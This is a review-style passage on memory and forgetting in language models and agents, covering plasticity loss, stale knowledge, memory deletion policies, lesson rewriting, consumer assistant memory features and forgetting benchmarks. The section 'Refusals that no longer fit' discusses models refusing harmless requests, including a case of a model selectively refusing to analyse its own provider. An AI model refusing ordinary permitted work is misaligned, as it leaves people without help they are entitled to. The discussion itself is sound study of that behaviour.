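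Transformers can still lose plasticity when the learning has to happen in the weights. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, switching languages after every 5 billion tokens. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of each model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

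Practice in other languages at first helped the larger models to learn Vietnamese. Eventually, every model began to learn it less efficiently. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in the model with 83 million parameters. The researchers fitted a formula to the starting points:

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.83

*T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and *P* is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size lets it train on about 1.8 times as many tokens before the decline begins. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. Some developers already train on more tokens than that. Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, received 15 trillion. But these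 predictions extrapolate to models more than 20 times larger than any in the experiment, and they cover only when learning starts to slow, not when the slowdown becomes a serious problem.

Abrupt language changes can't be the whole cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these declined too, though the largest declined later than it had when the languages rotated. Dormant units didn't explain the result either. They accumulated in two of the models the researchers examined closely, but not consistently in a third, which lost the most plasticity.

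A related effect appears in OLMo-1B, a released model with a billion parameters. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the model from different points in its initial training. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better before fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, it scored up to 3% lower than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers saw no such loss in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

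Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues classify this as loss of plasticity, but Springer and colleagues describe a mechanism that is partly forgetting. The longer a model's initial training, the more a weight change of a given size damaged what the model already knew. Smaller changes would protect that knowledge but limit what the model could learn from fine-tuning.

Later stages of training can also make a model rigid. Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples and then improve it with reinforcement learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics examples for either 2 or 32 passes. The table shows its average score on eight tests.

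| Fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

After 32 passes, the model put nearly all its probability on a single next word, so it rarely tried alternatives that reinforcement learning could reward. To repair it, Liu and colleagues averaged its weights with those of the original model, then restored the original values of the few units that contributed most to the overconfidence. As with the resets in the Atari games, the model first got worse and then learned more. Its low starting score inflates its gain of 12.1 points, but its final score was also the highest.

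The 32 passes were deliberately extreme, and the evidence from a larger model is mixed. On customer-service tasks, the overtrained version of an eight-billion-parameter model ended up worse at shop orders (70.3 against 78.3) but better at airline bookings (19.9 against 16.1).

Developers can also use initial training to prepare a model for later learning. Han, Bordt and colleagues varied weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, in models with up to four billion parameters (*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, 2026). Values above the usual 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning. In the longest-trained group, 0.1 gave the lowest error after initial training, but 0.3 gave the best model after fine-tuning. A developer who chooses a model by its initial error alone could therefore pick one that is harder to update.

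Small language models can clearly lose plasticity, and larger ones seem to keep it for longer. These studies don't establish whether plasticity loss limits the largest current models. An agent whose weights stay fixed in use can't lose plasticity while it works, so the question matters mainly to developers who keep training the same model instead of training a new one from scratch.

### Outdated knowledge that outlasts the correction

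A model with fixed weights can give outdated answers, sometimes even when it has also learned the current ones. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 cases in which one person replaced another in a role such as head of government, chief executive or head coach. They tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When the question gave no date, the models favoured the earlier holder in 53% to 54% of cases.

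In many of these cases, the model may never have learned who the successor was. The researchers therefore looked at cases where it could give the newer name when the question included a suitable date. In 4% to 10% of those, it still preferred the older name when the date was left out. Adding a phrase such as "As of 2024" produced the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. The phrase is simple enough to add routinely, which helps because the researchers' attempts to detect the conflicts automatically did little better than chance.

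Putting the current fact in the model's context is a more general remedy, but it doesn't always work. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) says that models often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in training. Other studies have found that models nearly always follow it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that these studies tested different situations, and that it matters whether the model has already given its own answer.

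He asked five models 450 factual questions and showed them statements that contradicted the right answers. When the statement came with the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the statement came after the model had answered, as a new source that disagreed, the rates fell to 85% and 84%. Well-known facts were harder to override. In the second case, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the statement for 85% of the most obscure subjects but only 54% of the most popular.

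The statements were false, so resisting them was correct. The results show how strongly trained knowledge competes with the context, but not how often it overrides a correct update. Still, they suggest that an agent should look up a fact that may have changed before answering.

### Refusals that no longer fit

Training can also put restrictions into the weights. Developers teach models to refuse certain requests by rewarding refusals and penalizing harmful answers. The learned restriction has no link to its source, so the model can't look up why the rule exists or whether it still applies. Refusing harmless requests during use doesn't weaken the restriction, because the weights stay fixed until a developer trains the model again.

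*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* compares a language model's selective refusals with learned helplessness. Its evidence is one 86-turn conversation with one model. The model readily analysed outside companies and fictional organizations, but when asked to do the same for its own provider, it gave replies such as "this functionality is not available". The paper calls this pattern "learned incapacity" and does not claim to identify its cause.

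One conversation can show that a model refused selectively, but not how common this is or why it happened. The provider may have wanted these refusals, and the model may have been right that it lacked the internal documents it would need. Earlier refusals could also have prompted later ones, much as the calendar agents copied their own earlier calls. In the paper's formula, refusal becomes likely when "alignment pressure" exceeds "competence", but both are inferred from the conversation they are meant to explain, so that conversation can't test the formula. The conversation also doesn't show that the restriction was once appropriate and later became outdated.

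Benchmarks of over-refusal, which count how often models reject harmless requests, can provide stronger evidence because they cover many requests and let researchers compare models. But a high count wouldn't show that a refusal is stale, since the refusal may have been wrong from the beginning. To test for staleness, researchers would need a rule that was right during training but that the developer later lifted. They could then tell the model about the change through a channel only the developer controls and see whether it still refused. The model should keep refusing when a user types the same words.

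## What to delete and what to keep

Developers can delete individual records from a memory store, unlike from a network's weights, but someone has to choose which ones before knowing what users will ask. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that this choice requires estimating each record's future value. Current systems generally approximate that value by how recent a record is, how often the agent uses it, how important it seems or how a language model judges it. Relying on any of these measures can lead to deleting something the agent still needs.

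### Age, disuse, contradiction and judgement

Many systems that delete by age use the forgetting curve of psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in which a memory's strength after time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). At a decay rate λ of 0.05 per day, a record loses half its strength in 14 days and 99% in about 90. That rate suits a parcel's delivery date, which matters only briefly, but not an allergy, which stays relevant even if the user mentions it only once.

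In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how well an assistant recalls important facts after most of its cache is deleted. The cache is the model's working data about the current conversation, which is separate from a memory store. In each of 100 invented conversations, a user made everyday requests and mentioned two important facts in passing, such as an allergy or a medication, then asked questions at the end that depended on them. With the full cache, the assistant recalled 97% of the facts. When a program kept only a fifth of the cache, recall fell to 0% if it kept the most recent text and to at most 1% if it kept the text the model had attended to most.

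Two of the attention-based methods recalled 83% and 87% when they could see the question before deleting anything. Until someone asks about medicine, a remark about penicillin may not look important. Of the assistant's 198 failures, 196 were safe because it asked the user for the missing fact. Having the model copy lasting facts to a separate list recovered 51% of them, and it missed the rest because it had not recognized them as worth storing.

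Deletion by disuse has a different flaw, which Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, describe with a simple formula. For a given question, the value of a memory is

value = (chance that the search retrieves it) × (improvement in the answer if it does)

A memory that the search never retrieves has a measured value of zero, however useful it would have been. In one test of long conversations, the search never returned 61 of the 113 memories that the questions required. In another, it missed 67% of the 359 required memories. When the researchers ranked memories for deletion by measured value, the list contained required memories about as often as a random list would.

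Reserving some places in the context for randomly chosen memories, and comparing the answers with and without each one, improved the estimates of each memory's value. This reduced the number of required memories lost per 100 deletions from 10.9 to 5.2. However, a memory's value for one question was a poor predictor of its value for the next, and no general score worked better than keeping everything.

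These results don't mean that every simple rule is bad. In the same tests, heuristic rules that ignored measured value selected required memories for deletion at most 0.11 times as often as chance. Deleting a record does no harm as long as the search never returns it, but the harm comes later, when a developer improves the search or a user words a question differently.

A contradiction is more direct evidence that a record is stale, and it triggers revocation. But a program can misjudge which statements contradict each other. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, describes a rule-based program that orders statements by time and ignores exact repetitions. Suppose a user says "I live in Boston", later says they have moved to Austin, then moves back and repeats "I live in Boston". The program ignores the last statement as a duplicate, concludes that Austin is current and marks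 Boston as outdated.

A program can also wrongly treat two compatible facts as conflicting versions of one fact. This happened in Vinayaka's tests on the multi-hop questions in MemoryAgentBench, which require several facts. The program often grouped facts about different relations together and deleted all but the newest, which lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 9% to 4%. When the program handled one step of the question at a time, deletion raised accuracy from 14% to 28%.

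Developers can also train a model to judge what to keep. Lia and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning What Not to Forget*, give the example of an access token, which an agent receives at login and needs for a later step. A method that selects by meaning could easily discard the token as noise. Their small trained scorer kept enough of such details to recover 93% of agents' accuracy with their full history.

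A trained memory manager learns only what its training tasks reward. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey, points out that the reward usually depends on the final answer alone, so nothing directly checks whether the memory is faithful. In *AtomMem* (2026), removing a trained manager's ability to delete made little difference, because the tasks mostly added facts that didn't conflict. Such training gives a manager little practice at recognizing stale records. It could also teach the manager to delete a user's allergies if no training question is about them.

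### A framework that combines the rules

Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, combine several of these criteria. Their framework for selective forgetting includes decay with time, deletion on request, removal of unsafe content and reinforcement of records that the agent uses often. It gives each record a score:

score = 0.4 × content quality + 0.3 × business value + 0.2 × recency and use + 0.1 × safety

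The first two terms range from 0 to 3 and the third from 0 to 2. The safety term is −10 for dangerous content, −2 for sensitive content and 0 otherwise. When the store exceeds its limit, the program deletes the lowest-scoring records.

The researchers tested this on 443,902 records from an assistant at China Mobile, a telecoms company, with storage space for 70% of them. The framework removed all 1,000 dangerous records they had added, and searches became faster. But it kept 99.99% of the records they had classed as general, such as page navigation, and only 70.4% of the important ones. A second test with data from 31 provinces gave almost the same result.

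Gu and colleagues present this as a trade-off between capacity and quality, but their formula should have produced the opposite result. A detailed answer from a high-value tool scores at least 2.1, while a navigation record scores at most 1.1. Deleting 30% of the records at random would have kept about as many of the important ones. The main results also measure speed and which records survived, not whether the assistant gave better answers.

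How a program deletes can matter as much as what it deletes. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) tested programming agents after removing parts of their earlier tool output. When the program cut out individual tokens, the agents sometimes mistook the remaining fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them. With half the output removed immediately, one agent got stuck in a loop in 67 runs, compared with 8 runs when the program removed whole outputs and left a notice in their place.

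### When filtering out stale memories backfires

Vinayaka's main experiment tests how accurately an agent must judge which memories are stale before deleting them helps. It has 530 questions about 1,936 invented memories, and each question comes with 9 to 11 memories. Some facts never change, while others change once, expire, or change and later change back. Some questions ask about the past.

A program labels each memory, for example as current or superseded, and deletes those labelled outdated unless the question is about the past. A language model then answers from the remaining memories. Because labelling and answering are separate steps, Vinayaka could add errors to the labels without changing anything else.

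With perfect labels, deletion raised accuracy for all three models, from 60.0% to 77.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 55.8% to 76.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 58.3% to 81.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. On 204 of the questions, Vinayaka then replaced a growing share of the labels with random wrong ones. At the highest error rate, deletion lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points for each model.

A second run with GPT-4o-mini also tested a milder method that keeps every memory but shows the model the labels. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 62.3% the model reached with all the memories and no labels.

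| Labels that were correct | Required current facts deleted | Change from deleting | Change from labelling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +18.1 points | +15.7 points |
| 89% | 5% | +10.8 | +9.3 |
| 83% | 9% | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 74% | 17% | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| 61% | 26% | −9.8 | −11.8 |
| 55% | 28% | −12.3 | −11.8 |

Labelling without deleting was no safer, because a wrong label could steer the model away from a correct fact that was still in the context.

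Deleting a current fact did more harm than keeping a stale one. Vinayaka tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 150 questions, introducing one kind of error at a time. When the only errors were stale facts being kept, the method still gained 18.0 points at a 20% error rate and 10.7 at 40%. When the only errors were current facts being deleted, it gained 4.7 points at 20% and lost 3.3 at 40%.

This difference affects how sure an agent should be before deleting anything. Let *p* be the chance that a memory is stale, *K* the cost of keeping it if it is stale, and *D* the cost of deleting it if it is current. Deleting is worthwhile only if *pK* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means

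*p* > *D* / (*D* + *K*)

If wrongly deleting a memory does three times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, the agent should be more than 75% sure the memory is outdated before deleting it. For a memory of an allergy, where the ratio might be a hundred to one, it should be more than 99% sure.

The overall accuracy of the labels is a poor guide to how much deletion will help, because it matters which facts are mislabelled. The rule-based program that confused Boston and Austin labelled 81% of memories correctly, but deleting memories based on its labels did not improve GPT-4o-mini's score. When the labels had random errors at about the same rate, deletion raised the score by 7.4 points.

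Vinayaka recommends testing deletion on questions like those the agent will face, and keeping everything without labels if no such test is possible. Vinayaka tried this by using half of the 204 questions to decide whether to delete at each error rate and the other half to measure the result. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for never deleting. The advantage over always deleting is small, and real systems don't make errors at random.

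The evidence is weaker outside the invented questions. On 100 MemoryAgentBench questions that Vinayaka had not used to develop the method, deletion raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 20% to 23%, which could be chance. The program had extracted the required evidence for only 26 of the questions, so deletion could make little difference either way.

### Keeping a record without using it

An outdated record can mislead a model only once it is in the context. In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) therefore keep every record in an archive and choose which facts to show the model for each question.

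In their example, Mira used to work at Acme and now works at Beryl, which is based in Lyon. A question about her current employer needs only Beryl, while a question about her previous job needs Acme. Asking which city her employer is in requires both the new job and the location of Beryl, which the agent may have recorded long before. Their system, RD-Forget, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the history together with the question and extracts the relevant facts. It assigns each one a slot made up of a subject, a relation and a scope, such as Mira's employment.
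2. If a newer fact occupies the same slot, the program marks the older one as superseded. Beryl's location has its own slot, so Mira's change of job doesn't affect it.
3. The program leaves superseded facts out of the view, unless the question concerns the past or how something changed.
4. A language model ranks the remaining facts, and the program passes on as many as fit within 2,048 tokens.

The researchers tested the parts of the system by removing them one at a time. The table shows accuracy with GPT-5.6-Luna on 86 questions about a long conversation, 78 about updated facts, and 100 multi-hop questions from MemoryAgentBench.

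| Version | Long conversation | Updated facts | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 91.9% | 93.6% | 74.0% |
| Keeps superseded facts in view | 68.6% | 60.3% | 51.0% |
| Extracts facts before seeing the question | 77.9% | 82.1% | 56.0% |
| Never brings superseded facts back | 88.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% |

Hiding superseded facts made the largest difference. Waiting for the question also helped a lot, for the same reason that the cache methods kept the allergy when they had access to the question. The last row understates the archive's value, because even in that version the language model could extract an old fact directly from the history.

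RD-Forget also outperformed ACE and ReasoningBank by 1 to 26 points with all four models tested. That comparison is less informative because those two systems were designed mainly to collect strategies from experience rather than to track changing facts.

The program can still hide a fact the question needs, as in Vinayaka's experiment, but the mistake affects only one answer because the program starts again from the archive for the next question. The main drawback is that a language model has to read the stored history for every question. The 2,048-token limit applies only to the facts it selects. For the questions about updated facts, the researchers supplied only the relevant conversations. An agent with years of records would have to search them first, and the results from Behnam and Wang show how much a search can miss.

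### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

An archive can hold records of what happened, lessons drawn from them, or both. Lessons are shorter and easier to apply to a new task, but an agent can damage them by repeatedly revising them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without a memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and had it update a set of lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds of updates, it solved 10 of the 19 puzzles.

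The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles GPT-5.4 failed, but the main text gives it as the share GPT-5.4 still solved, so the failure rate was about 46%. GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle when it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, so the information it received was not the problem.

The loss was smaller in a larger repetition. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without a memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten rounds.

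Zhang's project page, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, shows how one lesson deteriorated. The task was to recolour the largest object. After one round, the lesson gave "max size" as an example of what to calculate. After 50 rounds, it mentioned only a "derived per-object numeric attribute", which no longer specifies what to measure. Other lessons lost the conditions under which they applied. One was to use a heat source to change a substance's state, although many of the tasks involved cooling or freezing.

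To find out which part of the process does the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

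Allowing lessons to be deleted, not just added, raised accuracy by 14 points, so the harm came from rewriting lessons rather than from forgetting them. New lessons were also worse when written with the earlier ones in view, presumably because mistakes carried over.

Stronger models don't avoid the decline, even when they manage their own memory. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of puzzles without a memory. With one, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, which was still above the 40% it scored without a memory.

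Agents given all their original records also outperformed agents given lessons on other tasks, in 25 of 28 comparisons across two benchmarks. The exceptions include Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 74% with one kind of lesson and 66% with the records. Records also take up more space, and Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent can't keep adding them to its context forever.

### How a deleted rule can come back

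Suppose a shopping agent finds the right kettle at the top of the search results and stores the rule "buy the first result". It follows this rule in its next 20 tasks, some of which succeed anyway. A developer then deletes the rule. But the records of those tasks still show the agent buying the first result, so it may write the same rule again when it next draws lessons from them.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. Even after the developer deletes every copy of the rule, the agent can derive it again from behaviour that the rule caused. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) describes a different problem, in which a deleted fact survives in another note or summary.

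The evidence for this is suggestive. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often when they retrieved it than when they didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if they came from records made under a flagged lesson. The largest gap was 55 percentage points. However, agents may retrieve some lessons mainly for difficult tasks, which would make both the old and the new lessons look harmful. The researchers claim only an association.

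Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps records but no lessons:

1. For each new task, the agent looks up the results of up to ten similar tasks and uses them to decide how to use its records. It can read them directly, extract patterns of action from successes, write a plan based on successes or write warnings based on failures. As in the bandit methods that add a bonus, it favours approaches with little evidence so far.
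2. It retrieves up to five relevant records, plus one success for contrast if it is writing warnings, and writes the guidance if it has chosen to.
3. It carries out the task.
4. It saves the new record and the outcome, and discards the guidance.

The researchers tested this on household tasks in ALFWorld, shopping in WebShop and simple experiments in ScienceWorld, all simulated in text. The table shows the share of new tasks that agents completed after ten rounds of practice, averaged over three models.

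| What the agent keeps | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.5% | 37.5% | 26.9% | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 73.4% | 40.3% | 33.2% | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 70.2% | 44.5% | 33.3% | 49.3% |
| Records | 74.0% | 48.0% | 38.5% | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 82.7% | 51.2% | 45.8% | 59.9% |

Agents with both records and lessons did worse on average than agents with records alone, so the stored lessons seem to have hurt performance. Temporary guidance helped without increasing the average number of model calls. The benefit also depended on discarding the guidance afterwards, since agents that stored it for later tasks had success rates 3 to 28 points lower in the four settings tested.

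Deleting the worst lessons was not enough for the AutoRefine system to score well in these tests. It removes the lowest-scoring fifth of its established lessons every second round, and it averaged 46.7%. This doesn't show that all such pruning fails, because AutoRefine also differs from the other systems in how it writes and retrieves lessons.

Good lessons can still help. On 30 tasks in another benchmark, giving a model correct procedures raised its success rate from 23% to 40%, while incorrect ones lowered it to 20%. Having GPT-5.5 check each lesson before storing it raised the lessons-only agent's score on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the checked lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%.

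Discarding the guidance doesn't fully prevent agents from reproducing errors, because bad guidance can still influence a record that the agent later reads. The tests also used fixed sets of tasks in worlds whose rules never changed, so they don't show how well the method handles stale information. Raw records may be a disadvantage when information goes stale, since agents in *Experience Rot* coped worse with a changed tool when they had the full earlier conversation than when they had their own notes. Anti-Persistence gives less weight to old results when deciding how to use its records, but not when choosing which ones to retrieve. After a tool changed, it could therefore keep writing new guidance from successes with the old version.

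## Memory in deployed assistants: updating, clearing and requests to forget

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep a user's past chats as well as shorter memories drawn from them, so a deleted memory can remain in the chat it came from, much as a deleted rule can remain in the records of an agent that followed it. All three assistants let users correct and delete memories. Their makers publish much less about how well the assistants detect outdated memories without help.

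### What each assistant saves and updates

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts, which it saved mainly when a user asked it to. A year later, OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which goes through past chats and picks out what to remember. OpenAI redesigned this process in June 2026, partly to reduce outdated memories. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI升级ChatGPT记忆系统* (2026) that OpenAI judges memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and limits, and stays current. Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that paying users in the US would get the new version first and free users some weeks later.

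OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the new version continually updates a summary of the user. Users can correct the summary or, where the option is available, return to the old list. According to OpenAI, the summary may omit details that are less relevant or that come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. ChatGPT may also list sources under an answer, much like provenance links, but this list may leave out some of what shaped the answer. A user who finds no mention of cycling in the summary therefore can't be sure that ChatGPT has stopped using information about it. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026) criticized the redesign for limiting the audit trail.

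Claude used to summarize a user's chats every 24 hours, but it now saves separate topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Each topic is a short file that the user can read, edit or delete. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who mentions that a deadline has moved to September. Claude has the new date in the next conversation, even though the user didn't ask it to remember the change.

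By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health. This protects privacy, but it could leave a memory out of date. For example, if a user says they cycle to work and later mentions a broken leg, Claude might save the commute but not the injury. Users can allow Claude to save sensitive topics, but it then saves only what they mention from that point on.

Gemini generates "personalised insights" from past chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), and can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail. In November 2026, Google began to offer a Memory summary that sorts this information into categories such as work and relationships. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that users can edit the summary and see a history of changes. Google officially offers it only to US adults with a paid plan, but Keverenge could also open it outside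 the US with a free account.

Explicit instructions to Gemini stay until the user deletes them. One of the examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* is "Remember that I don't own a car." A user who later buys a car would have to remember saving that instruction and delete it. Google also warns that when a user changes or deletes an email or photo in another app, the change may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

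### Where deleted information survives

The table shows what can remain when a user deletes a piece of information in only one place.

| What the user does | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes only the memory | Past chats still mention it | The chat remains, and Claude can search it on paid plans | The chat remains, and Gemini may still use it |
| Deletes only the chat | A separate saved memory can remain | Topics saved from the chat remain | The information may remain in a connected app |

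ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" button, which makes future references less likely but deletes nothing from the original source. To remove a saved memory completely, a user has to delete the memory, the chat where it first came up and any copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Deleted information can return to ChatGPT's memory. If a user clears the memory, turns the feature off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. Claude starts from scratch after a full reset, and chats held while its memory was paused don't enter it later. But Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude can relearn a single deleted topic when it searches an old chat. Google doesn't say whether Gemini can regenerate a detail the user removed from the summary.

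In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) asked Gemini to remove "the fact that I have two cats". Gemini could then no longer say how many cats Ellis had, but it did recall a cat-related change to the summary. This single test doesn't show whether the number would come back weeks later. According to Ellis, users who want to remove everything have to turn off memory, delete their chats and turn off the setting that saves their activity.

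In Claude's older system, deleting a conversation also removed it from the memory summary. Now the topics stay, so users can delete chats without losing useful memories. But a topic, like the notes in Claude Code, can outlast the conversation it came from. Similarly, Gemini deletes chats after 18 months by default but keeps explicit instructions indefinitely.

### What the companies don't disclose

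The help pages from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe the controls in detail but not how the assistants decide that a memory is outdated. They leave out how a new statement replaces an old one, whether the model still sees the old one, and whether a change to one memory leads the assistant to recheck others. Rechecking matters because laboratory systems have often failed to connect a change in one part of a user's life with a belief about another.

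The pages also give no figures for how often an assistant uses an outdated memory. OpenAI published a comparison of its 2024, 2025 and 2026 memory systems when it announced the redesign. Such a comparison can show that a new version does better on the company's tests, but not how many users still get outdated answers.

### Asking a memory system to forget

The companies' delete buttons at least make clear which record the user wants to remove. A request in conversation is harder to carry out, because the system has to work out which of its records it covers. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* introduces a benchmark of such requests called BEMULA. It contains 50 long conversations with invented users, who make 135 requests of six types:

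- A factual request covers one fact, such as a home address.
- A compositional request covers several facts together.
- A semantic request covers a whole category, such as everything medical.
- An inferential request covers a conclusion that the user never stated but that follows from other facts. For example, the system could work out someone's age from the year they left school and how old they were at the time.
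- A temporal request covers everything from a certain period.
- A replacement request gives a new value for an old fact.

A system that never stored an address would seem to forget it perfectly. The researchers therefore made a second copy of every conversation, with small talk in place of each request to forget. A system generally gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it can recall that fact when given the copy. Further questions test whether it still knows unrelated facts and can learn a similar new one. Other questions test whether the deleted fact can be extracted indirectly, for instance through role play or by asking the system to confirm a guess.

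The researchers tested six memory systems, and also models that received the whole conversation without a memory system. The table shows some of the results.

| System and model | Recalled the fact when not asked to forget | Forgot it when asked | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, GPT-5.6-Luna | 84.4% | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |
| Mem0, GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
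| LightMem, GPT-5.6-Luna | 92.9% | 17.9% | 88.0% | 18.0% |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6-Luna | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| Whole conversation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.0% | 53.6% | 46.0% | 32.9% |
| LangMem, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.0% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 35.7% |

No system fully satisfied more than 2 of the 135 requests, and most satisfied none. This standard is strict, because one wrong answer to any related question fails the whole request. A system that answered each of ten questions correctly 80% of the time would pass only about 11% of requests if its errors were independent. But the individual scores for forgetting are also low.

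Several of the systems could not act on a request to forget when it arrived. The simplest stored "please forget my address" as another piece of conversation. SimpleMem writes notes on each stretch of conversation once and never edits them, and LightMem updates its memory only after the conversation.

Other systems lost or withheld too much. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a street address. It also stored fewer facts to begin with, which further lowered its score for keeping unrelated facts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash couldn't delete anything from the conversation it was given, but it often answered unrelated questions by saying it didn't have the information. Such answers account for 66 of its 81 failures to keep unrelated facts.

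Replacement requests, which are the most relevant to stale memory, went much better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. However, the old value usually remained, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of attempts to extract it. How much this matters depends on why the user made the request. Someone who has moved house mainly needs the assistant to use the new address, and the old one can stay in an archive, but someone hiding an old address from others who share the account needs it deleted.

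BEMULA uses synthetic conversations to test memory systems that developers build into their own products, and it does not include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Its results therefore don't show how well those consumer assistants forget.

### Do assistants get worse with use?

Some users believe that assistants improve as they learn about a user and then slowly deteriorate, as the technology journalist Grush describes in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (2026). Grush once ran a pretend stock portfolio with an assistant and made clear that it was just for fun. Almost six months later, when Grush was planning real investments, the assistant reported how much one of the fake stocks had gained. On another occasion, Gemini brought a fictional country from an old story into an unrelated writing project.

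In both cases, the assistant's mistake was to use a memory in the wrong setting. Neither memory had become outdated, since the stocks were never real and the country still belonged to its own story. Grush also describes old religious views and old editing rules that persist alongside new ones. Those would be stale memories, but they are illustrations, not reported incidents.

One person's account like this can show that a problem occurs, but not how common it is, and nobody counted the answers that memory improved. The models and memory systems also changed over the same period, so old memories may not explain the whole decline. The article's reader poll covers whether people clean up their memories, not how often they get a bad answer. Counting complaints would undercount the problem, because users don't notice every answer that rests on an outdated memory.

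Better evidence would come from a random sample of real conversations, with users confirming which memories were still true. Neither the companies' help pages nor Grush's article contains such data. OpenAI could start with the feedback it already collects from ChatGPT, where some users can mark a source as irrelevant. Researchers have also paid less attention to discarding information than to accumulating and retrieving it, according to a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents cited in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026).

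*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test how an agent's reliability changes after deployment while its model's weights stay fixed. The researchers ran six models with ten memory systems through more than 400 simulated histories of 50 to 200 sessions, in settings that included a personal assistant, a software project and a company's knowledge base. At intervals, the agents answered questions about earlier sessions, and a program checked their answers against a key. Accuracy tended to fall over time, faster with some memory systems than with others.

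The researchers call this decline aging and measure four kinds of it separately:

- Compression aging is the loss of details as the agent writes and rewrites its notes. They measure it as the share of facts missing from memory at the end.
- Interference aging occurs when similar memories crowd out the right one. They measure it as the fall in accuracy on facts that are still in memory.
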